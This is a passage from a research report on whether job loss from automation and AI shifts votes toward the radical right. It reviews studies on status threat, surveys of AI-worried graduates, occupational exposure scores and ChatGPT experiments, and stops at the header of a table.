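Dehdari's survey evidence bears more directly on professionals. Among low-skilled respondents, those who thought they might become unemployed were more likely to support the Sweden Democrats, but among high-skilled respondents they were less likely to. A survey like this cannot establish that fear of unemployment caused either pattern, but it gives good reason not to assume that insecure graduates will vote as insecure factory workers did.

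The radical right may gain more votes from workers who keep threatened jobs than from workers who lose them. *Does automation increase support for the far right?* (Jacobs, Tasin and Mannan, 2024) summarises research by Thomas Kurer on people in routine jobs in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Those who lost or left such jobs supported left-wing parties but also became between 6% and 15% more likely not to vote. Those who stayed in routine jobs were more likely to vote for the populist right. Researchers usually attribute this to fear of losing status, which the next section examines.

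Workers who stayed in routine jobs also far outnumber those who became unemployed. In a British study that Jacobs and colleagues cite, 64.5% of routine workers remained in routine work throughout the period and only 3.4% ended up unemployed. Routine work shrank mainly because employers hired fewer new people. If the same holds for AI, most of the political effect would come from professionals who still have their jobs and from graduates who never got a professional job. But Kurer's findings cover routine workers, and professionals might respond differently to the same fear.

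### How many votes does economic loss explain?

In *The Populist Backlash Against Globalization*, Scheiring and colleagues (2024) reviewed 36 studies that tried to establish whether economic insecurity causes support for populism. All 36 reported a significant effect. A recurring estimate was that insecurity explained about a third of recent surges in populist support. Jacobs and colleagues likewise attribute "up to one-third" of the rise in European extremism to economic causes, and they regard automation as a smaller part of that share.

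When every study in a field finds an effect, the published results may overstate it, because journals prefer clear results and researchers may set aside analyses that show nothing. Scheiring and colleagues tested for this bias by checking, among other things, whether results just above the threshold of statistical significance were suspiciously common. They found strong signs of bias. The link between insecurity and populism remained after they corrected for it, so the effect is probably real but smaller than a simple average of the published studies would imply.

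The political scientist Yotam Margalit argues in *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered* (2019) that many readers exaggerate the effect because they confuse what tips an election with what accounts for a party's support. In a hypothetical election, a party rises from 10% of the vote to 16%, and economic insecurity accounts for 2 of the 6 extra points. Insecurity then explains a third of the rise, in line with the meta-analysis, but only an eighth of the party's vote. The other seven-eighths of its voters would have supported it anyway, for example because of immigration. If the two largest blocs in parliament are a point apart, those 2 points may still decide who governs.

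Trump won Pennsylvania in 2016 by 44,292 votes, or 0.72% of the total. Frey and colleagues estimated that robots had moved just enough votes to produce that margin. Each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two, so about 22,000 people, fewer than 1% of Trump's voters in the state, would have been enough. The estimate can therefore be right about Pennsylvania even if more than 99% of his support there had other causes.

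*A Note on the Effect of Rising Trade Exposure* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2016) similarly calculated that Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and the presidency, if Chinese imports had grown half as much. In their later paper, Autor and colleagues describe this calculation as restrictive because it assumes that trade affected the election only by shifting local votes. Robots and imports cannot both be the sole cause of the result. In an election this close, the same is true of anything else that moved about 1% of voters, including a campaign decision or a news story in the final week.

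A shift of about one point also matters far more to a small party than to a large one. Frey and colleagues' preferred estimate implies that robots added about 1.1 points to Trump's share in the average American county. That is less than a fifth of the average county's 5.9-point rise in the Republican share, and a tiny part of Trump's national vote, which was nearly half of the total. For Europe, multiplying the estimate in *We Were the Robots* by the average growth in robots over two years gives radical-right parties a little more than 1 point. That would be about a fifth of their vote, which averaged only 5.7%.

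Such totals are rough, because a comparison between regions shows only how much more votes shifted in one region than in another. It misses effects shared by every region, such as national anxiety about automation, or cheaper goods that made voters everywhere a little more content. People who gain from new technology also vote, and Gallego and Kurer conclude that they outnumber those who lose and tend to support the political status quo.

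Margalit also doubts that economic loss always comes first. He argues that people's worries about immigration have little to do with their own finances, and that unease about cultural change can make people gloomier about the economy. This objection is weaker against the regional studies, because voters' unease about cultural change cannot have led foreign carmakers to buy robots. It is much stronger against surveys that ask people how secure they feel and whom they support, the main method researchers have used to study insecure professionals. Stanig told Dolan that his robot study should not be read as showing that economic distress is "the only or the main explanation" for the rise of the radical right.

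Election results depend on where the affected voters live as well as how many there are. American factory workers were numerous in a few closely divided states, so a small change in their votes could decide a presidency. Graduates in finance, law and software cluster in large cities, many of which vote heavily for one party. In elections decided by district or state, a shift of the same size among these graduates could change fewer results. Under proportional representation, where votes count towards seats wherever voters live, it would matter about as much as the factory workers' shift did.

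## Why did industrial displacement help the radical right more than the left?

In Western Europe, automation and Chinese imports mainly helped the radical right, even though workers whose incomes fall have more to gain from redistribution and left-wing parties usually promise more of it than their rivals. The best-supported explanation is that many of the voters who moved to the radical right had not become poor. They still had work but believed that people like them were losing status relative to everyone else, and higher benefits would not have restored it.

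The left also gained some support. Owen (2020) analysed international surveys from 1995 to 2016 and found that workers in routine occupations were more likely to want redistribution and to support either a left-wing party or a right-wing populist one. In Western Europe, the radical right's gains among workers at risk from automation came largely from the mainstream right, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's summary of a study by Im and colleagues.

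The risk of automation also does not reliably make people want redistribution. Gallego and Kurer review studies with conflicting results. A European survey linked routine work to support for redistribution, but a Spanish study found no such link. In eight countries, people who expected a machine or software to take their job wanted higher unemployment benefits but not more spending on pensions, education or retraining. In one experiment, information about automation did not change people's views on welfare. In another, it changed them only when the message also presented redistribution as a remedy for inequality. People may need a party or a union to make that connection for them.

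Many of those with the most to gain from redistribution do not vote. The political scientist Silja Häusermann argues in *The Future of Work* that low-paid service workers mostly abstain because no party mobilises them. The radical right instead draws support from skilled men in manufacturing, who earn more and are less often unemployed but, in her words, "feel the worst off". In *Dualization and Electoral Realignment*, she attributes their votes to fear of relative decline rather than to insecure employment.

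### Losing standing

Gidron and Hall (2017), in *The Politics of Social Status*, argue that loss of status explains why economic disadvantage can lead people to parties whose main appeal is hostility to immigrants. A factory worker in 1970 could take pride in being a hard worker with a steady job. Since then, such jobs have become scarcer, and employers, politicians and the media have come to prize skills and degrees. Women and ethnic minorities have also gained standing, and because status is partly relative, some men have experienced those gains as a loss.

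A radical-right party can offer a man who has lost his industrial job what larger benefit payments cannot. It tells him that he belongs to a great nation, a source of pride that does not depend on his job. It also directs his resentment at immigrants and at the establishment, which it says let him down.

Gidron and Hall tested the idea with surveys that asked people to place themselves on a ten-step social ladder. In 15 countries in 2009, people who placed themselves lower were more likely to have voted for the populist right. The predicted chance of such a vote was about 6% for people in a medium-high position and about 11% for people in a medium-low position with the same occupation, education, income and employment status. Gidron and Hall had expected support to be highest a few steps above the bottom, among people who still had some status to defend, but their data only partly supported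 this.

They then compared the average position of men aged 30 to 65 who had no more than secondary education with the national average. In 10 of 12 countries, these men stood lower relative to that average around 2014 than around 1990. Less-educated women started below them in most countries, but by 2014 had overtaken them in several, including Germany and the United States.

The link between these two findings is weaker than it looks. The voting analysis measured where people placed themselves on the social ladder at one moment, so it could not distinguish a man who had fallen to the fourth step from one who had always been there. Gidron and Hall had suitable data to connect falling status directly with votes for only four countries and small groups within them. Unhappiness with politics might also make people place themselves lower on the ladder.

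More recent studies come closer to measuring decline itself. *Who Is Left Behind?* separates people's rank in the income distribution from their finances. Suppose a machine operator's real pay rises by 5% in a decade while most other people's rises by 20%. He can buy slightly more than before but has fallen in the ranking. Among economic causes, the study attributes radical-right support more to this loss of rank than to worsening finances.

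In *Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support* (2025), Jacobs and Kayser studied decline between generations. According to a summary by Poliscidata, they found that downward mobility raised support for the far right while upward mobility had little or no effect. If so, the far right could gain support even in a society where equal numbers of people rise and fall.

### Keeping a threatened job and losing one

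Kurer (2020), in *The Declining Middle*, tested whether fear of decline and actual hardship have different political effects. Routine workers make this comparison possible because nearly all of them face the same threat but only some lose their jobs. They work in offices as well as factories and make up 25% to 30% of the workforce in rich democracies. To compare the two groups, Kurer used a *marginal structural model*, which weights people so that those who took different paths resemble each other in their earlier circumstances.

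In Kurer's account, a bank clerk who keeps his job while his occupation declines wants the old order back and turns to the populist right, while a clerk who is made redundant needs an income and leans left or stops voting. The first clerk's pay is adequate, but for fifteen years he has watched colleagues retire without being replaced. His son cannot get the same job, and younger graduates now outrank him.

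In an earlier version of the paper, Kurer reported that support for the populist right "withers" once people leave routine work, whether for something better or worse. Hardship does not easily explain this, because clerks who lost their jobs should then be the angriest. Similarly, Im and colleagues found a link between automation risk and radical-right voting among people who were just about managing on their income, but not among those who found it hard to get by. German voters before 1933 divided along somewhat similar lines.

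Kurer's distinction also helps explain why the radical right gained more votes than the left, since most routine workers kept their jobs and went on voting. Gallego and Kurer point out that these workers had also thought of themselves as middle class and had the means to make their discontent felt in politics.

The division between the two groups is not always so clear. *Left to right*, a study of 27 rich countries between 1995 and 2009, found that where the law gave stronger protection to people with secure jobs, people with insecure jobs became less likely to support trade unions and more likely to support the radical right. Insecure workers may therefore also turn right when they see unions and governments protecting other workers. Here too, how they compare with other workers seems to matter as much as the hardship.

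### Blaming trade and immigration

Economists generally attribute the loss of middle-income jobs more to technology than to trade or immigration. Yet populists campaign against imports and immigrants and rarely mention automation. If workers blame trade or immigration rather than technology, they may choose parties that promise tariffs and closed borders over parties that promise benefits or retraining.

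Gallego and Kurer suggest why workers might blame immigrants and China for job losses caused by automation. Workers can direct their anger at immigrants or China, whereas losing a job to a machine mainly hurts their self-esteem. Politicians can promise border controls or tariffs, but they have no equally simple remedy for automation. Automation is also slow, and an employer that leaves a post empty attracts less attention than one that moves a factory abroad.

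Two studies give some support to the idea that people may turn against trade or immigration when technology threatens or eliminates jobs. Wu found that workers at higher risk of automation felt less secure and were more opposed to free trade and immigration than other workers, but did not differ from them in their views on spending on technology. In an experiment by Di Tella and Rodrik, people who heard about workers losing their jobs to new technology became more supportive of protection against imports, although imports had not caused the job losses.

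The experiment shows that a story about technology can increase demand for tariffs, but not that displaced workers make the same mistake about their own lives. Wu's pattern could also arise without any mistake, because routine tasks are easy both to automate and to send abroad, which is why Owen's theory treats automation and global production together. A machine operator who opposes free trade may be right that it threatens him. In another experiment, by Zhang, information about automation did not change people's views on trade or immigration.

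Misplaced blame probably contributed to the radical right's success, but it doesn't fully explain it, because left-wing parties can oppose free trade too, as many trade unions have. Workers who blamed imports still had to decide which party would do something about them.

### What the parties offered

According to Gidron and Hall, centre-left and centre-right parties both moved right on economic policy over the three decades before 2017, which gave workers less reason to choose the centre-left. Radical-right parties moved left and became more believable as defenders of jobs and social protection. As economic differences between parties narrowed, many put more emphasis on national identity, immigration and social values. These issues tend to draw middle-class voters to the left and working-class voters to the right.

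Established parties also said little about automation. Gallego and Kurer report that it seldom appeared in election manifestos, and that when it did, most parties proposed adopting technology faster. Working-class politicians had been disappearing from parliaments since the early 1980s, so few people in the established parties had done the jobs being automated. According to the Institute for the Future of Work, only the radical right offered a return to an imagined past, while most mainstream parties were optimistic about new technology.

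Gidron and Hall themselves point out a problem with this explanation. In the United States, the two main parties had been growing further apart for decades, yet a right-wing populist won in 2016. Radical-right parties in Europe have also said relatively little about economics. Party platforms can help explain why workers lost interest in the centre-left, but not why opposition to immigration attracted so many of them.

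Party programmes matter more to the choice between left and right. In a conference paper, Gidron and Hall (2017) found that people who felt socially marginal tended either not to vote or to vote for the populist right or the radical left. A feeling of lost status can therefore lead people to support either side. Similarly, in the United States, competition from Chinese imports helped conservative Republicans in mostly white areas and liberal Democrats in areas where non-Hispanic whites were a minority.

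### Did status threat or hardship elect Trump?

A related theory concerns groups rather than individuals. When members of a dominant group feel that its position is threatened, they become more attached to hierarchy and conformity and more hostile to outsiders. If economic decline produces that feeling, it could increase support for strong leaders and strict immigration rules without first creating demand for higher benefits.

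Researchers have found it hard to measure threat separately from the attitudes it should explain. For example, citing voters' hostility to immigrants does little to explain why they vote for an anti-immigrant party. Scales of racial attitudes raise a similar problem. Fiorina (2024) notes that scholars still dispute whether a widely used scale of "racial resentment", created four decades ago, measures only prejudice. Experiments avoid part of this difficulty. Reminding white Americans that they will become a minority made them more conservative on average and, in one study, more favourable to Trump. But these experiments concern population change, so they provide little evidence about the effects of losing a job.

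The best-known argument for group threat is Mutz's (2018) *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote*. She used interviews with the same Americans in October 2012 and October 2016 to see which changes in their lives or opinions went with a move towards the Republican candidate. People whose income had fallen, who had lost a job or who felt worse off were no more likely than others to move towards Trump.

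Other changes did predict such a move. One was a rise in *social dominance orientation*, which is scored by agreement with statements such as that superior groups should dominate inferior ones. The scale does not measure whether people feel threatened, and psychologists usually treat the orientation as a stable trait, but Mutz relied on earlier research in which scores rose when people felt threatened. She also asked people for their own positions on trade, immigration and China and the positions they thought the candidates held. Voters moved towards Trump when they saw him as closer to their views than Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate in 2012, had been, or saw Clinton as further away than Barack Obama had been.

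The dispute depends on the size of these effects. Changes in the candidates' positions on trade raised the probability of a Republican vote by almost 5 percentage points, and changes in their positions on China raised it by about half as much. The rise in social dominance orientation added only about 1 point, and immigration lost Trump more support than it won him. Mutz's conclusion about status therefore relies heavily on treating opposition to trade and suspicion of China as signs of status threat.

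Morgan (2018), in *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote*, reanalysed Mutz's data and disagreed with that classification. He counted views on trade and China as economic because Trump had presented trade as a question of jobs for working people. In a separate 2016 survey that Mutz had also used, white voters without a degree were about 24 points more likely to favour Trump than those with one. The difference shrank to about 7 points once Morgan accounted for economic views, and to about 1 point when he added views on immigration and foreign policy. Measures of status threat alone reduced it from 24 points to less than 1. He concluded that material interests and status threat probably explain the difference equally well.

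Morgan also found problems in the panel. Only 51 voters in it had switched parties between 2012 and 2016, 25 from Obama to Trump and 26 from Romney to Clinton. These were too few for the method Mutz said she had used to analyse votes. Her published code used a simpler method that did not compare each voter in 2016 with the same voter in 2012, and it left out race and education. When Morgan analysed how warmly people felt towards the candidates, economic variables accounted for 8.5% of the change between the two years and status variables for 3.5%.

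That last comparison supports Morgan less than it appears to. A question on whether the national economy was doing better accounted for 7.9% by itself. People tend to think the economy is doing badly when they dislike the party in power, so some respondents probably gave gloomier answers because they already preferred Trump. Changes in household income and in whether people were looking for work accounted for 0.2% and 0.1%, so Morgan's figures on personal hardship agree with Mutz's.

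Mutz replied in *Response to Morgan* (2018) that a large body of research has found only weak links between people's views on trade and their own jobs or skills, and that people judge trade by what they think it does to the country. Their attitudes to foreigners and other racial groups strongly influence that judgement. This is a good argument against attributing opposition to trade to self-interest, but it does not show that concern about status is the cause. A retired teacher in Ohio may oppose imports because she thinks they have ruined her town, without fearing for her pension or for the status of white Americans. Fiorina notes that one person may class as cultural a variable that another classes as economic.

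The panel also began too late to rule out an effect of long-term decline, because most of the loss of American manufacturing jobs occurred between 2000 and 2010, before the first interviews. The analysis compares each person with his or her earlier self, so people whose circumstances did not change contribute nothing to the estimated effect of a change. Morgan gives the example of 55 voters with household incomes of $20,000 to $24,999 in 2012, of whom 21 were in the same band four years later. Kurer's clerk, who keeps his job while the bank shrinks, would also appear unchanged. Mutz's result is therefore good evidence that recent personal losses did not move many voters to Trump, but long economic decline could still have produced the anxiety about status that she describes.

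### What would apply to graduates?

Fear of losing status is the explanation most likely to apply to graduates. Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far-right political parties* concludes that the far right's core supporters are people who feel they have something to lose, rather than those who already see themselves at the bottom. Lawyers and software engineers have more status to lose than clerks did. Their children may also fall below their parents' occupational level, as in the research by Jacobs and Kayser.

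However, professionals who lose status might turn to different parties. Industrial workers lost standing partly because society came to value degrees more, so a party that praised ordinary work and attacked educated elites offered them some of that standing back. The same message offers little to a lawyer whose degree is losing its value. She might prefer a party that promises to protect her profession, or one that attacks the owners of AI companies.

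Kurer's distinction would apply to established professionals who keep their jobs but see their field shrinking. It fits new graduates less well, because they have neither kept a threatened job nor lost one. The closest evidence is a German panel study, cited by Gallego and Kurer, in which Mitsch found disproportionate support for the radical right among young voters entering occupations that machines could take over. That study predates generative AI, so it provides little evidence about graduate work.

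Professionals who lose work to AI seem less likely than machine operators to overlook the technology's role, because chatbots are familiar, the companies that make them are well known, and some employers name AI when they cut jobs. But professionals can still blame foreigners when they compete with them directly. One study examined American technology workers' attitudes to Indians on H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreigners. Mutz cites it as an exception to the rule that economic self-interest has little effect on views of immigration. Graduates could also blame programmers in countries with lower wages, whom employers can hire to work remotely.

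Whether threat would make graduates more authoritarian is less clear. Most of the evidence concerns race, national decline or workers without degrees, and scholars generally agree that going to college makes people more tolerant. Their tolerance might protect graduates from this effect, or it might come from the comfortable lives that most of them have led.

Industrial workers often agreed with the left on welfare and with the right on immigration, and many voted on immigration. A socially liberal graduate who lost income would not face this conflict, because she would agree with the left on both. Yet Knotz found that graduates who feared losing their jobs to technology were more likely than others to support the populist right and less likely to support the left. Their views on social policy accounted for only a small part of the difference, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that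 insecure graduates would simply vote for higher benefits.

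## Do professionals exposed to AI vote differently?

Graduates who fear that technology will take their jobs are slightly more likely than other graduates to support the populist right. In the largest survey the difference is about 3 percentage points, and nobody has yet established that the fear causes it. Studies that score occupations by their exposure to AI have produced conflicting results on which parties gain. In Britain, people who studied the university subjects most exposed to AI moved very slightly to the left in their opinions and hardly changed how they voted. Nearly all of this evidence concerns expectations, because few professionals had lost work to AI when researchers collected the data.

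### When digital technology paid off

Research on AI and voting starts from evidence about workers who gained from computerization. Using a British panel, Gallego and colleagues found that every extra £1,000 of computing equipment and software per worker in an industry raised a graduate's take-home pay by about 40 pence an hour, or £768 a year. It also raised the chance that a graduate supported the Conservatives by about 0.6 percentage points, and the chance that they supported whichever party was in government by about 1.5 points.

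Two motives could explain this. A better-paid graduate may want lower taxes and a smaller state, which in Britain favours the Conservatives, or may reward the governing party. Under the Labour governments before May 2010 these motives conflicted, and neither party clearly gained among graduates whose industries were digitalising. Both motives favoured the Conservatives once they led the government after 2010, and the political effects come mainly from those years.

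If AI reversed the gains, professionals who lost pay would want more redistribution and would turn against the government. Neither motive would lead them to the radical right, except where it was the main opposition. The British panel cannot confirm this, because its main estimates cover only people who were still in work. The size of the winners' response is also uncertain, because the estimated Conservative gain among graduates rose from 0.6 to 2.2 points when the researchers used American investment in the same industries as an instrument.

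### Graduates who fear for their jobs

Knotz's 2022 survey of 27 countries asked people which party they would vote for if a national election took place the next day. Among graduates who felt at risk from technology, 17.3% chose a populist or radical-right party, compared with 14.3% of graduates who did not feel at risk.

The gap stayed at about 3 points after Knotz adjusted for age, gender, income, industry, country and several other differences. If there were no real gap, one at least this large would turn up in only about 2 samples in 100 (p = 0.021). This is reasonable evidence that a gap exists, but its size is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about half a point to about 5.5 points.

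People without degrees showed no such gap. Those who felt at risk were, if anything, slightly less likely to support the populist right, although research on industrial workers would predict the clearest effect among people without degrees. Knotz found a partial explanation among the least educated. In that group, support for the populist right among those who felt at risk rose with household income and reached around 30% in better-off households, which fits the idea that people turn right when they have something to lose. Graduates who felt at risk were still less likely to support the populist right than people without degrees, of whom 22% to 24% did.

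Support for left-wing parties was about 2 points lower among worried graduates, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.11). The gap became statistically significant when Knotz dropped his control variables, and also when he replaced the list of industries with a single score for each industry's exposure to AI. He suspects that his main analysis, with its many controls, was too imprecise to detect a real fall. But the significant results may partly reflect differences between industries rather than an effect of fear, because those analyses did not compare workers within the same industry. People who work in education, for example, lean left and feel a little safer from technology than people in finance. Support for green parties and for conservative or liberal parties barely differed between worried and unworried graduates.

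These results depend on how Knotz grouped the parties. He put the Alternative for Germany and the French Rassemblement National in the populist and radical-right group, but left out parties he regarded as extremist, such as Poland's Ruch Narodowy. His left-wing group runs from the German Social Democrats to Podemos in Spain and Syriza in Greece, and leaves out communist parties. A Spanish engineer who switched from the Socialists to Podemos would therefore stay in the same group. To check for such movement, Knotz separated the mainstream left from the radical and populist left in 13 Western European countries. Worried graduates were slightly less likely to support either, though neither difference was significant, so the survey shows no sign that the populist left was gaining from their fears.

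The survey leaves open whether the fear or the politics came first, and it recorded occupations only crudely. Knotz could compare people in the same industry and with similar incomes, but not people in the same job, such as two analysts. Graduates in clerical jobs tend to worry more about technology than those in professional jobs, and they may also have more reason to be disappointed in their degrees. Part of the 3-point difference may therefore be between graduates who never reached the professions and those who did.

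In Dehdari's Swedish survey, high-skilled people who feared unemployment were less likely to support the radical right, which also counts against a general rule that fear of job loss increases such support. Dehdari asked about unemployment from any cause, while Knotz asked about machines, software and AI. The two results could both be correct if what people believe caused a job loss affects whom they blame for it.

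The policies that worried graduates wanted make their support for the populist right harder to explain. They favoured unemployment benefits, basic income and taxes on robots more than other graduates did, and spending on education and training less. But people who wanted generous compensation were less likely to support the populist right and more likely to support the left. Knotz calculated that the demand for compensation limited the populist right's gain, so something else must have pushed these graduates towards it. He suspects that threat made them more authoritarian, but the survey had no questions that could test this.

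### Why exposure scores point both ways

People's politics may influence how they answer surveys about their fears. Scoring each occupation's exposure to AI avoids this problem, because an accountant's opinions do not change the score researchers give to accountancy. However, two studies that used such scores in Europe reached opposite conclusions.

Padilla's *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* combines three waves of the European Social Survey from 26 countries, all conducted before ChatGPT's release. It scores each occupation's exposure by comparing its tasks with the capabilities described in AI patents. People in more exposed occupations were more likely to support radical-right parties. Padilla attributes the link to blaming migration for labour-market problems and to declining political trust. But because the survey questions different people in each wave,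 it can show only that exposed workers trust politicians less than other workers do, not that any individual worker has lost trust.

Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, found almost the reverse in Western Europe. Workers in more exposed occupations were less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Lall's explanation is that many highly exposed workers expect AI to make them more productive and better paid, and do not think the risk to their jobs has grown as much, so they see less need for a generous welfare state, which the left has long offered and the populist right increasingly offers too. If so, they resemble the graduates in the British panel, who gained from computers and moved towards the Conservatives.

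Part of the conflict may come from how exposure is scored. Patents can cover systems for inspecting goods or controlling a chemical plant, so a score built from patents may rank some technicians and plant operators above people who mainly write. But in the index by Felten and colleagues, judges and financial examiners rank near the top. Two researchers who report how "exposed workers" lean politically can therefore be describing different people.

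Education can also reverse a result. In an invented example, 80 of 100 graduates and 20 of 100 non-graduates work in exposed jobs. The radical right has the support of 12% of the unexposed graduates and 15% of the exposed ones. Among non-graduates it has the support of 22% of the unexposed and 25% of the exposed. Exposure goes with 3 extra points of support at both levels of education. But a researcher who ignored education would find this:

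Exposed workers: (80 × 15%) + (20 × 25%) = 17 supporters in 100

Other workers: (20 × 12%) + (80 × 22%) = 20 supporters in 100

Exposed workers now seem 3 points *less* likely to support the radical right, because most of them are graduates. Researchers normally adjust for education, but pay, social class and the kind of degree can distort the comparison in a similar way, and studies differ in which of these they take into account. Westerman, Andersson and Lindh (2026), in *Automation risks versus skill requirements*, argue that research has paid too much attention to automation and too little to the skill that a job requires. In the European Social Survey, people in jobs with higher skill requirements expected fewer economic difficulties and were less inclined to vote for the radical right. Skilled jobs also tend to score high for exposure to AI, so exposed workers may seem calm partly because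 their jobs are skilled.

Occupations also differ in whether AI helps the people in them or replaces them. A second study, Knotz's *The Political Effects of the AI Revolution* (2025), scored occupations for both exposure and *complementarity*, the extent to which AI adds to a worker's value. A judge, for instance, may use AI to search case law, but the public will probably still want a person to give the ruling. People in occupations with high exposure and high complementarity were less likely to support redistribution and right-wing populists, which matches Lall's result. People in occupations with high complementarity but low exposure were more likely to support both, possibly because they could benefit from AI but have seen little of it. These results concern people whom AI could help, so they do not settle how people vote when AI can do most of their work without them, which is the group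 most relevant to this report.

The study also found that the first pattern had weakened over two decades while the second had strengthened. AI did very little in most offices in the early 2000s, so it can hardly have caused any political differences at that time between occupations now called exposed and the rest. Teachers, bankers and engineers have long had their own political leanings, and AI exposure scores for their occupations will reflect those leanings. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers have to show that the differences changed when the technology arrived.

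Exposure scores also don't measure what workers expect. Green, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, surveyed a representative sample in Great Britain and found that 24% of workers expected AI to harm them in their work and 10% expected it to benefit them. These expectations were related to the exposure scores, but also to education, gender, age and sector of employment. Workers who expected to benefit supported redistribution about as much as those who expected harm, which is a problem for Lall's explanation, in which people who expect to gain want less redistribution. The two groups did differ over immigration and over spending on education and training, so if expectations about AI change votes in Britain, these issues may matter more than taxes and benefits.

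### Students from exposed subjects

Researchers can compare the same people before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. *From Aspiration to Disillusion?* (Inglese 2025) does this with the British Election Study's internet panel, which surveyed its members 29 times between 2017 and 2024. It concentrates on people who had been in education before December 2022. These students chose their subjects before anyone could know which degrees generative AI would make less valuable, which removes one of the main objections to comparing occupations, that people may have chosen them with AI in mind.

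Inglese gave each degree subject an exposure score based on the chance that its graduates would enter each of 373 occupations, how exposed each occupation was to AI, and how the number of advertised vacancies in it had changed. A law student's score thus depends mostly on vacancies in legal work, and a physics student's on vacancies in several fields.

As their subjects became more exposed to AI, students grew slightly more supportive of redistribution and placed themselves slightly further left. On a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), one standard deviation of extra exposure was associated with a shift of at most 0.03 points. Inglese then made a stricter comparison, testing whether students in more and less exposed subjects diverged after ChatGPT's release. The largest shift to the left was 0.04 points, about the same as one student in 25 moving one point along the scale. Inglese ran nine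 versions of this test, covering three attitudes and three exposure scores, and only one result was statistically significant, a small increase in support for redistribution.

Votes changed even less. With one of the three scores, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised support for Labour by 1 point. With another, it lowered support for Labour by slightly more than 1 point, though that estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Support for Reform UK, Britain's main radical-right party, changed by no more than 0.3 points on any measure. Inglese thinks the limited gain for Labour looks more like a vote against the government than a move to the radical right, since the Conservatives held office for nearly all of the study period.

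This is the closest thing so far to a study of AI's effect on future professionals, and it does not support the idea that their worries help the radical right. But the data end in 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, when many of the participants had barely begun their careers. American payroll records show that the employment gap between young people in exposed occupations and their peers kept widening after that. Inglese leaves open whether career pessimism could eventually move graduates to the radical right, once it combines with distrust of the economic system.

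### Where AI created jobs

AI appears to have helped the Democrats in the 2024 US presidential election. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, compared 2,715 counties and found that the Democratic share of the vote shifted more in the party's favour between 2020 and 2024 where employers had increased their advertising for people with AI skills. The study concerns job creation, so it does not show that professionals who lose work to AI turn left.

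To measure AI hiring, the researchers calculated, for each occupation in each county, how much the share of job advertisements mentioning AI skills changed between the elections. They weighted each change by the occupation's share of the county's jobs in about 2009 and added up the results. For example, if accountants held 5% of a county's jobs in 2009 and the share of accountancy advertisements mentioning AI rose from 1% to 3%, accountants would add 0.05 × 2, or 0.1 percentage points, to the county's total.

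A one standard deviation increase, roughly one extra AI job advertisement per thousand, was associated with a 3.4-point rise in the Democratic vote share. The rise was about 5 points in places where Republicans had won more than 70% of the vote, and about 2 points in Democratic strongholds. Since the Democrats lost the election, the estimate means that they did better in counties with AI hiring than otherwise expected.

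Antoniades and colleagues give two reasons for the shift to the left. The first is that some voters rewarded the party in the White House for a good local economy. In surveys from places with more AI hiring, moderates and independents approved more of President Biden, reported less unemployment and thought better of the economy. The second is that the population changed. In areas that already voted Democratic, AI hiring went with a growing share of educated residents, who tend to vote Democratic, so a county could move left even if no resident changed their mind.

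The estimate is surprisingly large beside the one or two points for robots and Chinese imports, which eliminated many jobs. One advertisement in a thousand seems too little to have moved 3.4% of the vote by itself. The advertisements are more likely a sign of a wider boom, and the researchers similarly present them as evidence of local expansion. They accounted for local industry, education, trade, robots and the pandemic, and found no comparable effect between 2016 and 2020, before firms used AI widely. But they measured the change in advertising within each county, whereas a standard shift-share study would use changes elsewhere. Anything that improved a county's job market and also made it more Democratic could therefore have affected the result.

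If voters rewarded Biden's party for AI jobs, they may punish whichever party is in power when AI eliminates jobs. Antoniades and colleagues expect the right to gain if left-leaning and moderate voters come to see AI's economic effects as harmful. Firms can also create AI jobs while cutting other openings. A bank that advertises for machine-learning engineers may hire fewer trainee analysts, and a count of AI job advertisements would miss that reduction.

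### Trying the technology

Most people in these studies had not used generative AI at work when they answered. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, tested the effects of using it in an experiment. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age people in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts and asked them to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a difficult passage. They told a randomly chosen half to use ChatGPT and the other half to work without it. After the tasks, they asked everyone about jobs, AI and politics.

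The researchers had predicted that people who used ChatGPT would become more afraid for their jobs and would dislike the technology. On average, however, users were no more worried about losing work. They were 5 to 8 points more likely to consider AI beneficial and 7 to 10 points less likely to see it as a threat or to want the government to restrict it. Yet they also became more favourable to government-provided training and placed themselves further to the left.

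Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who tried ChatGPT expected to do well themselves but became more aware that others might not. They call this a *sociotropic* response, one based more on a person's view of society than on their own interests. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. It also fits poorly with the written answers, in which people who had used ChatGPT were less likely than the others to write about job losses and more likely to write about AI's limitations.

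The move to the left came mainly from people without degrees. They started to the right of graduates, but after using ChatGPT the two groups had much the same opinions. The only clear change in graduates' political views was greater support for training. Using ChatGPT also made people without degrees more afraid of losing their jobs to someone with better technical skills. The share with this fear rose from 6% to 14%, while among graduates it fell from 11% to 8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

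The experiment captured first reactions in a single sitting of about half an hour. A programmer who has worked with AI every day for three years and has seen her team shrink might answer differently. The researchers also did not ask about votes, and they put the left–right question after the questions on social policy. They note that someone who had just endorsed more training and better unemployment benefits may have chosen a position further left to be consistent.

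### How many votes could worried graduates move?

A difference of 3 points among worried graduates would mean a much smaller change in a national election, because most voters are not worried graduates. The effect on the national vote is the product of three numbers:

national shift = graduates' share of voters × share of graduates who feel at risk × difference in support

Suppose graduates are 40% of voters, close to the 39% of workers in the British panel who had a degree or another higher qualification in 2015. Suppose also that a third of these graduates feel at risk, as in Knotz's survey, and that the fear raises their support for the populist right by 3 points.

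0.40 × 0.33 × 3 = 0.4 points

Out of 1,000 voters, 400 are graduates, and about 133 of those graduates feel at risk. Three percent of them, or four people, choose the populist right because of their fear. The result depends heavily on the inputs, as these alternatives show.

| Assumption | Graduates' share of voters | Share who feel at risk | Difference in support | National shift |
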